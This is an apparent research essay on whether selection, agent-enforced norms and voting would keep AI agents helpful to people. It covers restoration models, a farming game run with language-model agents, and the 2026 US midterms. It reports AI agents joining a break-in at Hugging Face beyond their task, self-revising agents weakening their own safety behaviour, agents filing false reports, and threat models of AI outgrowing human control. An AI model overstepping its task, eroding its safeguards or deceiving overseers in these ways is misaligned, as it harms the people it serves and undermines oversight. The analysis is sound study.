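For example, suppose a shared failure happens in 10% of rounds. In a normal round, an agent that helps leaves 1.8 copies and one that doesn't leaves 2.0. After a failure, people restore most of the helpers. Helpers then leave 1.0 copies on average, and the others leave 0.1. The table shows how much different lineages grow over nine normal rounds and one failure. In the last column, agents that don't help can partly restore themselves and leave 0.6 copies after a failure.

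| Agents that help | Copies per agent, normal round | Copies per agent, after a failure | Growth over ten rounds | Growth if non-helpers leave 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 51-fold | 307-fold |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.55 | 177-fold | 258-fold |
| 90% | 1.82 | 0.91 | 199-fold | 210-fold |
| 100% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 198-fold | 198-fold |

Agents that don't help leave more copies on average, 1.81 a round against 1.72. But a failure hits the whole lineage at once and undoes more than three rounds of doubling. Growth compounds, so long-run success depends on the expected logarithm of the growth factor, the measure of fitness from the first section. If *f* is the proportion of agents that help, this is

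0.9 ln(2 − 0.2*f*) + 0.1 ln(0.1 + 0.9*f*)

which is highest at *f* = 0.9. A lineage in which one agent in ten doesn't help slightly outgrows one in which they all do, because it gains more in normal rounds than it loses in failures. Harris also finds that long-run success depends on compounded growth, in a model where people control AI reproduction directly.

In the last column, the lineage that never helps grows fastest. The calculation assumes that helpers still leave only 1.0 copies after a failure, perhaps because self-restoration adds nothing for an agent that people have already restored. Lo and Zhao instead add self-restoration to human restoration for every agent. Helpers would then leave 1.5 copies, and selection would favour agents that help 40% of the time. That share would fall to zero only when each agent could restore 0.9 copies without people.

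### Two thresholds

If people offer nothing except restoration, the share of helping that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1)

with negative results counting as 0 and results above 1 counting as 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is the fraction of its normal growth that an agent gives up by helping. The accuracy of targeting, *s*, is the chance that people restore an agent that helped, and they restore one that didn't with probability 1 − *s*. An agent that people restore leaves *h* copies, and any agent can add *a* copies by itself.

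The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is how much of the lineage's incentive to help is lost because people also restore some agents that didn't help. The third grows as agents become able to restore themselves. In the example, *p* and *c* are both 0.1. People restore ten in eleven agents that helped and one in eleven of those that didn't, and each restored agent leaves 1.1 copies. The formula then gives 1 − 0.1 − 0, or 90%.

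Helping disappears if targeting is too inaccurate or self-restoration is too strong. The table shows how these limits depend on how often failures occur, assuming that helping reduces normal growth by 10%.

| | Failures in 10% of rounds | Failures in 2% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Most helping that restoration can support | 100% | 20% |
| Accuracy needed if AI can't restore itself | 66% | 86% |
| Self-restoration that ends helping under perfect targeting, relative to human restoration | 111% | 20% |

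If failures are rare, selection may not favour helping people, even among AI systems that are only a fifth as capable as people of restoring themselves. Engineers who made AI more reliable would also weaken selection for helping, because a lineage that seldom fails has little need for people to restore it.

### How AI could outgrow people's help

A lineage could protect itself against failure, such as by paying for backup servers. In the example, helping people reduces an agent's normal growth by a tenth and adds 0.9 copies after a failure, so it returns nine copies for each unit of growth given up. If backup servers returned ten, selection would favour a lineage that spent about 9% of its resources on them and nothing on helping people. Lo and Zhao find that helping declines gradually when self-restoration improves without the lineage spending resources on it, but when the lineage has to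 spend resources, helping falls to zero as soon as self-restoration gives the better return.

Even without better technology, growth in the AI population could weaken selection for helping by leaving less human help for each agent. Suppose each agent in the example can restore 0.1 copies by itself, which lowers the favoured share of helping to 80%. If the number of agents doubles and people can't do more repairs, the share falls to 70%. It reaches zero when there are nine times as many agents. The decline becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the population, and helping can return.

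This dilution depends on the type of repair. Technicians who replace burnt-out chips in one data centre can't work in another at the same time, but a single software patch can fix every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao assume the first type when they study dilution and the second when they study how human and AI populations affect each other. Dilution doesn't change the favoured share if AI can't restore itself at all. Agents then get less help after a failure, but humans are still their only source of it.

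### Who would check which agents helped?

Accurate targeting requires somebody to find out what each agent did before deciding whether to restore it. If the resulting good behaviour benefits everyone, targeting is a public good, so people can benefit without helping to provide it. Everyone would like others to do the checking, much as each buyer in the previous section preferred that others refuse suspicious machines.

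Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people. One type uses resources to check which agents are helpful and restores those, while the other restores agents at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, those who check always do worse, so checking dies out, and then helpful AI does too.

Checking can survive if those who do it get some extra benefit, as a hospital might if it vetted AI agents and got better service from them. But this only works if enough people check. In the example, if AI can't restore itself and the people who check never make mistakes, agents have no incentive to help unless at least 31% of people check. With failures in 2% of rounds, the threshold is 71%. Below this level, a person who checks gets nothing for the effort. Above it, each additional person who checks makes AI more helpful and checking more worthwhile, so the habit can eventually spread to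 everyone.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, which makes this part of the model far too slow. They assume that 25 to 120 generations of AI pass in one human generation, so AI would change drastically before inherited human traits did. But the free-rider problem doesn't require inheritance. A company that saw its rivals skip expensive audits and suffer no disadvantage could stop its own within a year. A government could pay for audits with taxes, though, which the model leaves out.

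Lo and Zhao also find that if checks are imperfect, penalising unhelpful agents directly can favour agents that only appear to comply. They find that any real gains may fade once the controls end.

### Helpful enough for AI, but not for people

Selection can favour some helping and still leave people worse off. In the model, agents that help make the human population grow faster and other agents make it grow more slowly. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The human growth rate is

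*g* + *E*[*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*]

where *g* is how fast the population would grow without AI, *E* is people's exposure to AI, and *b* and *d* are the benefit and harm per unit of exposure.

Suppose that *g* is 1% per generation and that *b* and *d* are both one percentage point. If 40% of agents help, as in the example with self-restoration, each unit of exposure lowers human growth by a net 0.2 percentage points, so the population shrinks once exposure exceeds five units. At least half the agents would have to help to keep people safe at any level of AI abundance, but a lineage that helped that often would grow more slowly than one that helped 40% of the time.

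Dependence gives people some protection, though less than Butler hoped. In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive people to extinction, under some further assumptions about exposure and restoration. As people become scarcer, they restore fewer agents, so the AI population shrinks after each failure and does less harm. In one simulation where only 20% of agent activity was helpful, the human population declined until AI collapsed, then recovered, and AI began to grow again.

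If AI can grow without people, this protection disappears, and luck may determine what happens. Two of Lo and Zhao's simulations began identically and differed only in the timing of failures. In the first, AI suffered five failures during the first human generation. This slowed its growth and gave people time to multiply, which let them restore more agents and so made helping more valuable. The second had only one failure. AI became abundant before it became helpful enough for lasting human growth, and the human population dwindled toward zero. In 1,000 runs, AI became that helpful within ten human generations 52% of the time.

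The equation for human growth is the least convincing part of the model. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they don't derive it from production, consumption or competition for resources. Birth rates have generally fallen as countries got richer, so helpful AI might make people much better off without increasing their number. It seems more sensible to read "human growth" as growth in people's wealth or control over resources, and to ignore the predictions about extinction.

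Even after this change, only luck or deliberate policy would make the share of helping that AI lineages evolve match the share that people need. The evolved share depends on failures, costs, targeting and self-restoration, while the needed share depends on how much good and harm AI does, and the two formulas have no terms in common. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Linn's model, the rate of drug invention depended on patients' income, not on how ill they were.

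Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AI depended entirely on people for restoration. AI became helpful enough in only 2.4% of them. They stress that the 2.4% isn't a probability, because nobody knows the realistic range for the inputs, particularly for how often an entire lineage would fail. They also tried more favourable ranges for four inputs: the frequency of failures, the accuracy of targeting, the cost of helping and the share of helping that people need. Changing any one of these raised the figure to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%.

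### Would real copies spread their bets?

The insurance argument assumes a lineage can mix its behaviour, with some agents helping while others copy themselves. But copies of one model run on the same weights and tend to act alike, which is why their shopping mistakes, discussed earlier, didn't average out. Lo and Zhao show that if all the agents in a lineage made the same choice as each other in every round, selection would favour either always helping or never helping, except in an exact tie.

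Full coordination can work for or against people. In the original example, always helping beats never helping, so full coordination would raise the favoured share from 90% to 100%. But if every agent could add 0.5 copies by itself after a failure, full coordination would lower the share from 40% to zero. Helping would vanish once agents could add about 0.47 copies by themselves, compared with 0.9 without coordination.

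The pace of change is also uncertain. In the first example, a lineage that helps 90% of the time takes about 1,350 rounds to double in size relative to one that always helps, because the two grow at nearly the same rate. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulations, typical populations took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to the favoured share. At three months to a year per generation, that is at least 150 years. But populations in these simulations change only because better-suited lineages outgrow the rest. Lo and Zhao's comparison of three kinds of evolution shows that populations can adapt much faster when they learn and test variants of themselves, and AI developers already do both.

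Faster learning helps people only if agents learn to behave well. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, finds that experience can shift an agent's conduct toward whatever its environment rewards. This is alignment only to the extent that the environment rewards appropriate conduct.

### How restoring AI differs from buying it

A customer who pays for AI rewards it in normal times, while restoration matters only after something breaks. In the model, regular rewards are a much stronger incentive. Selection favours full-time helping if

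(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

where *B* is the reward as a fraction of an agent's normal growth. If people reward the right agents 90% of the time and helping costs 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This remains true however rare failures are and however well AI can restore itself. When Lo and Zhao added a reward of 20% to their 400,000 combinations, AI was helpful enough in 36.4% of them instead of 2.4%.

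This makes the autonomy threshold less alarming while people remain good customers. An agent that can restart itself on a backup server still has a reason to help people if helping pays better than the alternatives. But the reward people must offer depends on those alternatives. If other AI systems began paying twice as much for an agent's time, people would have to pay about twice as much too. A fall in the human share of demand, *q*, could therefore end the regular rewards and leave restoration by people as the main incentive, at a time when AI might be learning to do without it.

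Restoration could still give people influence that doesn't depend on their wealth. An unemployed technician might be the only person nearby who can repair a damaged cable. But she would probably repair it for whoever paid her. If AI systems had their own money, they could hire technicians without having helped anyone, and targeting would fail even though the systems still depended on people for repairs. To prevent this, technicians would have to refuse some paid repairs, but each would have a reason to accept the work before someone else did.

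When subscribers persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, they were rewarding a personality they liked, whether or not it was good for them. OpenAI made the final decision for all the copies at once. Deciding for all of them together doesn't by itself undermine the model, because if developers restored each lineage in proportion to how often its agents had helped, the arithmetic would be the same as if they judged the agents one by one.

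### How much does AI still depend on people?

AI clearly still needs people, but it is hard to say how close it is to Lo and Zhao's threshold. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies from 2025 that disagreed about how close models were to replicating on their own. Neither showed an AI system sustaining itself without human help while acquiring resources and evading detection.

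Those studies tested models that are now old. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation. The break-in shows that agents can get into other people's computers, but it doesn't show that they could keep themselves running there for months.

Full independence would require much more. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do this work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says such a population is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years and less than a 10% chance within 20.

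Lee points out that robots wear out and lack the dexterity of human hands. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in the heads of its workers. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that capable enough systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

AI could reach Lo and Zhao's threshold long before Cotra's milestone. To cross the threshold, a lineage needs only a partial ability to recover from failures, which might mean having backup copies and enough money to rent servers. It could have both while people still make all the chips. Selection could then stop favouring AI that helps people, at least if all they offered the lineage was restoration after failures, even though it would die out without them.

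The number of people AI depends on also matters. Cotra asks whether a thousand people, following instructions through earpieces, could do the physical work that robots couldn't. Lee's rough guess is tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered all over the world. Even 50 million people would be less than 1% of humanity. Selection would favour AI that treated those workers well, but everyone else would benefit only if the workers insisted on it.

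## Could AI agents keep one another serving humans?

Suppose AI no longer needed even those workers and, unlike in Ely and Szentes's market, people owned nothing and had no money to spend. People could then influence AI agents only through the principles they had given the first ones. Chassang asks whether those principles alone could keep later generations of agents serving people.

### A farming game

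Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. Every round, each barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and if both agree to trade, both get beer. Each then divides its beer between people and investment in its own expansion. Some farms die every round, and agents win the replacements in proportion to how much they invested. A new farm inherits its owner's principles.

Selection works against sharing, because an agent that gives half its beer to people has half as much left to expand with. Suppose 100 farms all trade with one another and each makes one unit of beer. Ninety give half of it to people, and ten give nothing. The sharers invest 45 units in total and the selfish farms invest 10, so the selfish farms get 18% of the new farms despite being only 10% of the existing ones. If 40 farms die and are replaced each round, selfish farms become the majority in about eight rounds.

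In human societies, a norm that burdens the individuals who follow it can still spread if it helps their group do better than others. Chassang points out that sharing with people gives AI agents no such benefit, since even a population where every agent shares grows more slowly than one where none do. But no agent can make beer alone, so agents can punish selfish ones by refusing to trade with them.

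### Refusing to trade with selfish agents

If every farm shares its beer and refuses partners that don't share, a lone selfish farm makes no beer and dies out. But a farm that shares but doesn't refuse anyone does just as well as its neighbours, because every farm it meets shares. These tolerant farms can become common by chance. If farms that share give away half their beer, a selfish newcomer can spread once more than half of the farms are tolerant.

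A second rule, against trading with tolerant farms, has the same weakness, because farms lose nothing by dropping it. Chassang proves that no finite number of levels of such rules is stable.

A recursive rule avoids this problem. Farms with this rule, which Chassang calls norm enforcers, refuse to trade with any farm whose principles are weaker than their own, and the rule itself counts as one of those principles. A farm that drops any of its principles therefore loses its partners. Norm enforcers that share half their beer drive out selfish farms if the selfish farms start as less than a third of the population. If selfish farms are exactly a third, an enforcer trades in two-thirds of its meetings and invests half its beer, while a selfish farm trades in one-third and invests all its beer, so both types expand equally fast.

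Recursive rules, which also govern how agents enforce rules, can protect bad behaviour as well as good. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents learned to punish those who failed to punish cheats. But in two of the ten runs where prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating.

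### One invasion or many

The result for norm enforcers assumes a very large population, a single small group of mutants, and unlimited time to recover. In a finite population where mutants keep appearing, chance will eventually give selfish farms more than a third of the population. Chance can also bring enforcers back, but they would need more than two-thirds of the farms before they started to win.

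This difference matters a lot in the long run. Suppose there are ten farms, one changes hands at a time, and norm enforcers share half their beer. By Chassang's formulas, a single selfish mutant takes over a population of norm enforcers 2.6% of the time, while a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population about once in 20,000 attempts. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, norm enforcers run all the farms only 0.2% of the time. With more farms, that percentage is even smaller.

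The formulas also imply that norm enforcers could keep sharing for an extremely long time before the collapse, if mutations were rare enough. With 100 farms, a lone selfish mutant has about four chances in a billion billion of taking over.

Chassang's solution is a "pragmatic" enforcer that applies its principles only when enough other farms have them too. In one version, it trades with everyone and shares nothing while pragmatic farms make up less than half of the population. Once they reach half, it trades only with other pragmatic farms. It starts sharing its beer when they reach 85%, and shares half of it once they reach 95%. The table compares how much beer each type can invest per round.

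| Enforcers' share of farms | Norm enforcer | Selfish rival | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A pragmatic enforcer never invests less than its selfish rival, so selection never works against it. Chassang proves that if the thresholds are suitable and mutations are rare and symmetric, pragmatic enforcers run all the farms at least half of the time. With ten farms and the thresholds above, they do so about 99% of the time. This falls to just under half if mutations that weaken the principles are a hundred times as common as those that restore them.

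The drawback of this resilience is that people get nothing whenever pragmatic enforcers have less than 85% of the farms. If such a period lasted long enough, people might die out before sharing resumed.

### Four constitutions in simulation

Chassang also ran the game with an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, making all the decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced per round. Every farm began with the same constitution, a short list of principles in plain English that its trading partners could read.

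All four constitutions told farms to return at least 50% of their beer to people, although the pragmatic one allowed 30% when a farm's partner made no commitment to share. Simple enforcers refused partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners who weren't selective about their own partners. Pragmatic enforcers applied these restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the previous round. Otherwise, they asked only that a partner return some beer.

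The table combines the stability results with averages from ten runs per constitution.

| Starting principles | Stable against rare mutants | Stable under repeated mutation | Total beer to people | Share of beer to people | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | No | No | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Trade only with sharers | No | No | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | Yes | No | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
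| Pragmatic enforcement | Yes | Yes | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Norm enforcers returned a larger share than simple enforcers, but they refused so many trades that people got about the same amount of beer. Pragmatic enforcers delivered the most, but people would have received nearly twice as much, about 8,500 units, if every farm had kept trading freely and sharing half.

Sharing declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, farms that began with any of the first three returned about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic farms returned more than the others throughout. The ranking was the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Pragmatic enforcers also came first in single runs with gpt-5-mini, though norm enforcers delivered less than simple enforcers in one of them.

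The simulation is only a loose test of the theory of pragmatic enforcement, because the pragmatic farms never completely stopped sharing. Chassang also changed the sharing rule and the trading rule at the same time, so the results don't show which change helped. Farms that share 30% instead of 50% have more beer left for expansion, which might explain part of the gain.

### Why the principles weakened

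Farms could lose their principles even without competition, because they kept rewriting them. Each constitution had ten slots for principles. Each round, a farm had a 25% chance of replacing whatever was in one random slot with a new principle based only on its latest results. This step alone gave the sharing rule a 2.5% chance of being replaced each round, so half of the farms would lose it within about 27 rounds unless the new text happened to restore it.

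Every farm then revised its whole constitution, following a prompt to preserve existing principles but also add useful facts, such as which seeds grew best. The constitution was the farm's only memory, so practical knowledge and promises to people competed for the same limited space.

Chassang set the mutation rate high to make the simulations cheaper. Pilgrim and colleagues included a comparison run with random replacement in their market experiment, but Chassang reports none, so we can't tell how much of the decline in sharing came from selection.

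Other evidence suggests that self-revision can weaken safeguards without any competition. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal-assistant agents ordinary tasks and let some of them revise their instructions, memory or tools. The self-revising agents later failed safety tests in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for otherwise identical agents that couldn't revise themselves. One agent rewrote a tool so that it hid sensitive details only on request. The gap probably overstates the usual danger, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the self-revising agents would fail and the others wouldn't.

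People could store the sharing and trading rules where agents can't edit them, and give agents separate space for facts about seeds. But fixed rules can become harmful when circumstances change. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) used an automated search to find rules for six agents that could contribute tokens to a shared pool. The resulting rules told agents to contribute everything and spend tokens to punish any agent that didn't. These rules did best when the pool multiplied contributions by 1.5, but worst when it multiplied them by 0.75, because agents were then forcing one another to waste tokens.

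Agents that voted on their own rules adapted better to the change. In 30 runs across three games, they suggested measures such as a 5% penalty for low contributions but never proposed paying to punish others. People who want agents to enforce sharing might therefore have to include enforcement in the original principles.

### If agents can't see one another's principles

The farms can refuse selfish partners only because they can read those partners' constitutions. Developers can publish an AI system's principles, as Anthropic does for Claude, but Chassang notes that it is harder to check whether an agent applies them in every decision.

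Economic theory suggests that it matters a great deal whether agents can see one another's principles. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models randomly matched players whose preferences evolve. A stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, but if they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could earn more by acting differently. In the farming game, a farm with hidden principles could always earn more by keeping its beer. But visibility alone doesn't favour people, because "efficient" here means best for the players, and farms lose the beer they send to people.

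*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that couldn't see each other's principles. Each of 512 simulated users chose an AI model and told it to play either selfishly or for the common good. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy those who earned more. Depending on the game, 9% to 19% of users ended up with the cooperative instruction when agents played in groups of 64, compared with 18% to 56% in groups of four. Small groups helped cooperation spread because a group of only cooperators sometimes did very well. Small groups wouldn't help people in the farming game, because a group of farms that share has less to expand with than a group of selfish farms.

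Agents might instead learn about hidden behaviour from reports by others, but selfish agents can lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, mixed honest agents with others that had learned bad behaviour from training on unrelated material, such as harmful medical advice. One report was enough to remove any agent. In simulated social media marketing and in a competition between chatbots, the bad agents filed so many false reports that honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In a fishing game, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, since overfishing by others also hurt them.

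The most reliable remedy was to check reports and give each reporter a reliability score, with a larger penalty for each additional false report. With a penalty factor of 3, for example, an agent's score starts at 0.67 and drops to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. The system investigates an accusation only when the accusers' scores add up to at least 0.67, so after one false report an agent needs other accusers to trigger an investigation. This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

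### If agents can choose their partners or work alone

A rare selfish farm struggles in Chassang's model because it meets partners at random, and most of them refuse to trade. If farms could search for partners, selfish barley growers would find selfish hops growers. They would trade as often as the enforcers and have twice as much beer to invest, so the enforcers' refusal to trade with them would achieve nothing.

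Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, prove more generally that when agents choose their partners, those that value only dealings with their own kind and try to maximize their joint earnings do at least as well as any rival. This holds even if nobody can see anyone's type. In the farming game, a group of such agents would do best by keeping all its beer. Partner choice often helps agents cooperate with one another, but here it would probably work against people.

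Refusal also can't pressure an agent that doesn't need a partner. Chassang acknowledges that the approach can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated. A few companies could still supply the underlying models, as long as many separate agents used them and needed each other. But an AI agent that grows barley might be able to copy itself and have the copy grow hops, which a human farmer can't do.

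Some agents refused to take part in the break-in at Hugging Face. In logs quoted by Chassang, one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another recognised that the attack was outside the task but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. The refusals didn't stop the attack, because the other agents could carry on without the ones that refused.

### A substitute for human demand

People in the farming game buy nothing, give no new instructions and can't vote, so the arrangement is a substitute for human demand, though it works partly the same way. Enforcers drop partners that fail people, much as the assistant in the weekend trip example would drop a bad booking agent. But they do so because of a rule someone wrote at the start, and no customer is involved.

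A fixed rule doesn't adjust when people want something different. If people wanted bread instead of beer, producers who sold to them would switch to bread. Farms following a rule to send beer would keep sending it, and strict enforcers might refuse to trade with the first farm that baked bread instead. If people could amend the rule, the farms could respond to what people wanted now, and the amendments would be human demand again.

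People could also become customers again if they could sell some of the beer they received. If farms shared half their output, as the first constitutions required, people's spending could be well above the 20% threshold in the first section's example. But sharing fell to 6% under three of the constitutions, and at that level people's spending would be far below the threshold.

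## Would voters still shape AI if the state no longer needed their work?

Unlike people in the farming game, citizens of a democracy can vote, and each vote counts the same however little money the voter has. On Imas's island, the 100 workers who lost their wages to machines would still outvote the 10 owners. So voters could in principle keep AI useful to people even after the human share of demand, *q*, had fallen far.

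### How votes select AI systems

Elected governments can require a permit before a developer releases a model, and an agent without one loses its legal customers. They can make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which lowers the earnings of harmful systems relative to safe ones. They also buy AI for schools, hospitals and armies, and decide where companies may build data centres.

These tools can address harms that customers ignore. People misled by an influencer's AI-written posts aren't the AI's customers, but they can vote for a candidate who promises to make such posts expensive. Liability is less equal than the vote, because US courts base much of the compensation for an injury on the victim's lost earnings, so it usually costs more to injure a surgeon than a cashier. If wages disappeared, that part of the compensation would shrink for nearly everyone unless legislators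 changed the rules.

Legal penalties might not have to be large. In the first section's example, with *q* at 0.1, the human-serving agent earned 0.975 per round and its expansion-oriented rival earned 1.025. A penalty that reduced the rival's earnings by more than 0.05 per round, or about 5%, would put the human-serving agent ahead. If people had no spending left, the penalty would have to exceed 0.1.

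But regulators face the same targeting problem as customers. If they penalised the rival 75% of the time and mistakenly penalised the human-serving agent 25% of the time, each penalty would have to be twice as large as with perfect targeting. Penalties also can't make the human-serving agent grow. At 0.975, its numbers still shrink unless someone buys more from it. Governments could do so through public procurement, which would also raise *q*, because a government that answers to voters spends on goals people chose.

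### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections on November 3. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats for Democrats and 44 for Republicans. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

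AI was on many voters' minds but probably decided few votes. Before the election, only 3% of voters in an NBC poll called AI data centres the country's most important issue (*It was a data center election after all*, Reason, 2026). Afterwards, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove 1% of votes, less than any other issue on his list (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Newsweek, 2026). Yet 56% of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since a voter can name only one top issue but can call any number major.

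A vote for a candidate is also an imprecise measure of a voter's views on AI, because it covers every other issue too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

Local ballot measures isolate the question better. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests over data centres. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. Some of the 27 only expressed opposition, but others have legal force. Edgewater, Florida, for example, put a ban in its city charter, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

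Even a binding ban on data centres selects poorly among AI systems. The same data centre can run a medical assistant or a scam, so a ban stops both. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning to investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. That would slow AI down and make computing more expensive, but it wouldn't favour agents that help people over those that don't.

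The elections weren't a clean test of votes against money either. Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, according to Hashim. But by Gage's count, AI-focused political groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million on the industry's side. The Washington Post, cited by the Xinhua reporter Huang (2026) in *国际观察丨美国中期选举*, gives a broader figure of over $185 million for the AI giants' spending on the midterms. Because the spending estimates differ so much and the elections were a Democratic landslide, nobody can tell how much either side's money mattered.

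### From campaign attention to law

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The election improved the odds for such bills but did not change any federal law. The new Congress takes office in January, and WilmerHale expects it to start with hearings, document requests and subpoenas. These could cover how companies test models before release and how the Department of War's relationships with AI developers have influenced what it buys.

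Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks even strict liability is possible, which would make developers pay for harm whether or not they had been careless. These rules would come much closer to selecting for safe AI than a data centre ban would.

The bill would still have to pass. If Democrats ended up with 56 senators, as Hashim assumed they might, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills. To override a presidential veto, they would need 67 votes, including eleven Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. President Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), though Hashim thinks the defeat could change his mind. Democrats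 may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that many different types of Democrats won, with little consensus among them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that democratic feedback works over years or decades, while technology changes much faster. Americans elect a Congress every two years. If an AI generation lasts between three months and a year, as estimated earlier, two to eight generations pass between elections.

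### Why states have listened

Slowness might be fixable, but a more basic objection is that governments may have listened to voters partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work and fight in wars. Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument about the economy appeared in the first section, make this parallel argument about states. Mass education and wider political rights were partly responses to those needs. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders or let a rebellion succeed.

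AI could weaken all of these dependencies at once. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' skills and health. If machines did the policing, the government would have less to fear from protests. Redistribution could make the imbalance worse by leaving people reliant on payments from a government that no longer depends on them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Rulers who can live on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their people, and Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces human work to have the same effect on governments and companies. They worry mainly about the incentives of powerful people, while Kulveit and colleagues also consider a gradual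 change that leaves no person in charge.

Being needed by the state doesn't fully explain why people have political influence. Pensioners in rich democracies pay relatively little tax on earnings and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have no vote and little influence. People who are useful but lack political rights have little protection. It is harder to tell whether political rights would last if the state no longer needed the people who hold them. Pensioners have kept theirs, but they share those rights with millions of workers whom the state still needs.

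### Does oil weaken democracy?

A rentier state is a country that lives on income from something like oil rather than on taxing its people. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which covers 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, started much of the statistical debate about whether such states are less democratic. After adjusting for income and several other differences, Ross found that countries relying more on oil exports were less democratic five years later. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending weaken people's demands for a say in government, and that oil pays for repression.

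Oil exporters might differ from other countries in ways Ross couldn't measure, so Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), looked at what happened after oil discoveries, whose size depends largely on geology. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels (roughly Iraq's original endowment, and an amount few countries have ever found) left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades.

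Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the effect. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests resource income went with more democracy. Similarly, *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy* (2012), by Markus Brückner, Antonio Ciccone and Andrea Tesei, found that when higher oil prices raised an exporter's economic growth by one percentage point, its democracy score rose by about 0.2 percentage points immediately and about 2 in the long run.

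Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after this change. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the income, and a long data series mixes the periods before and after nationalisation.

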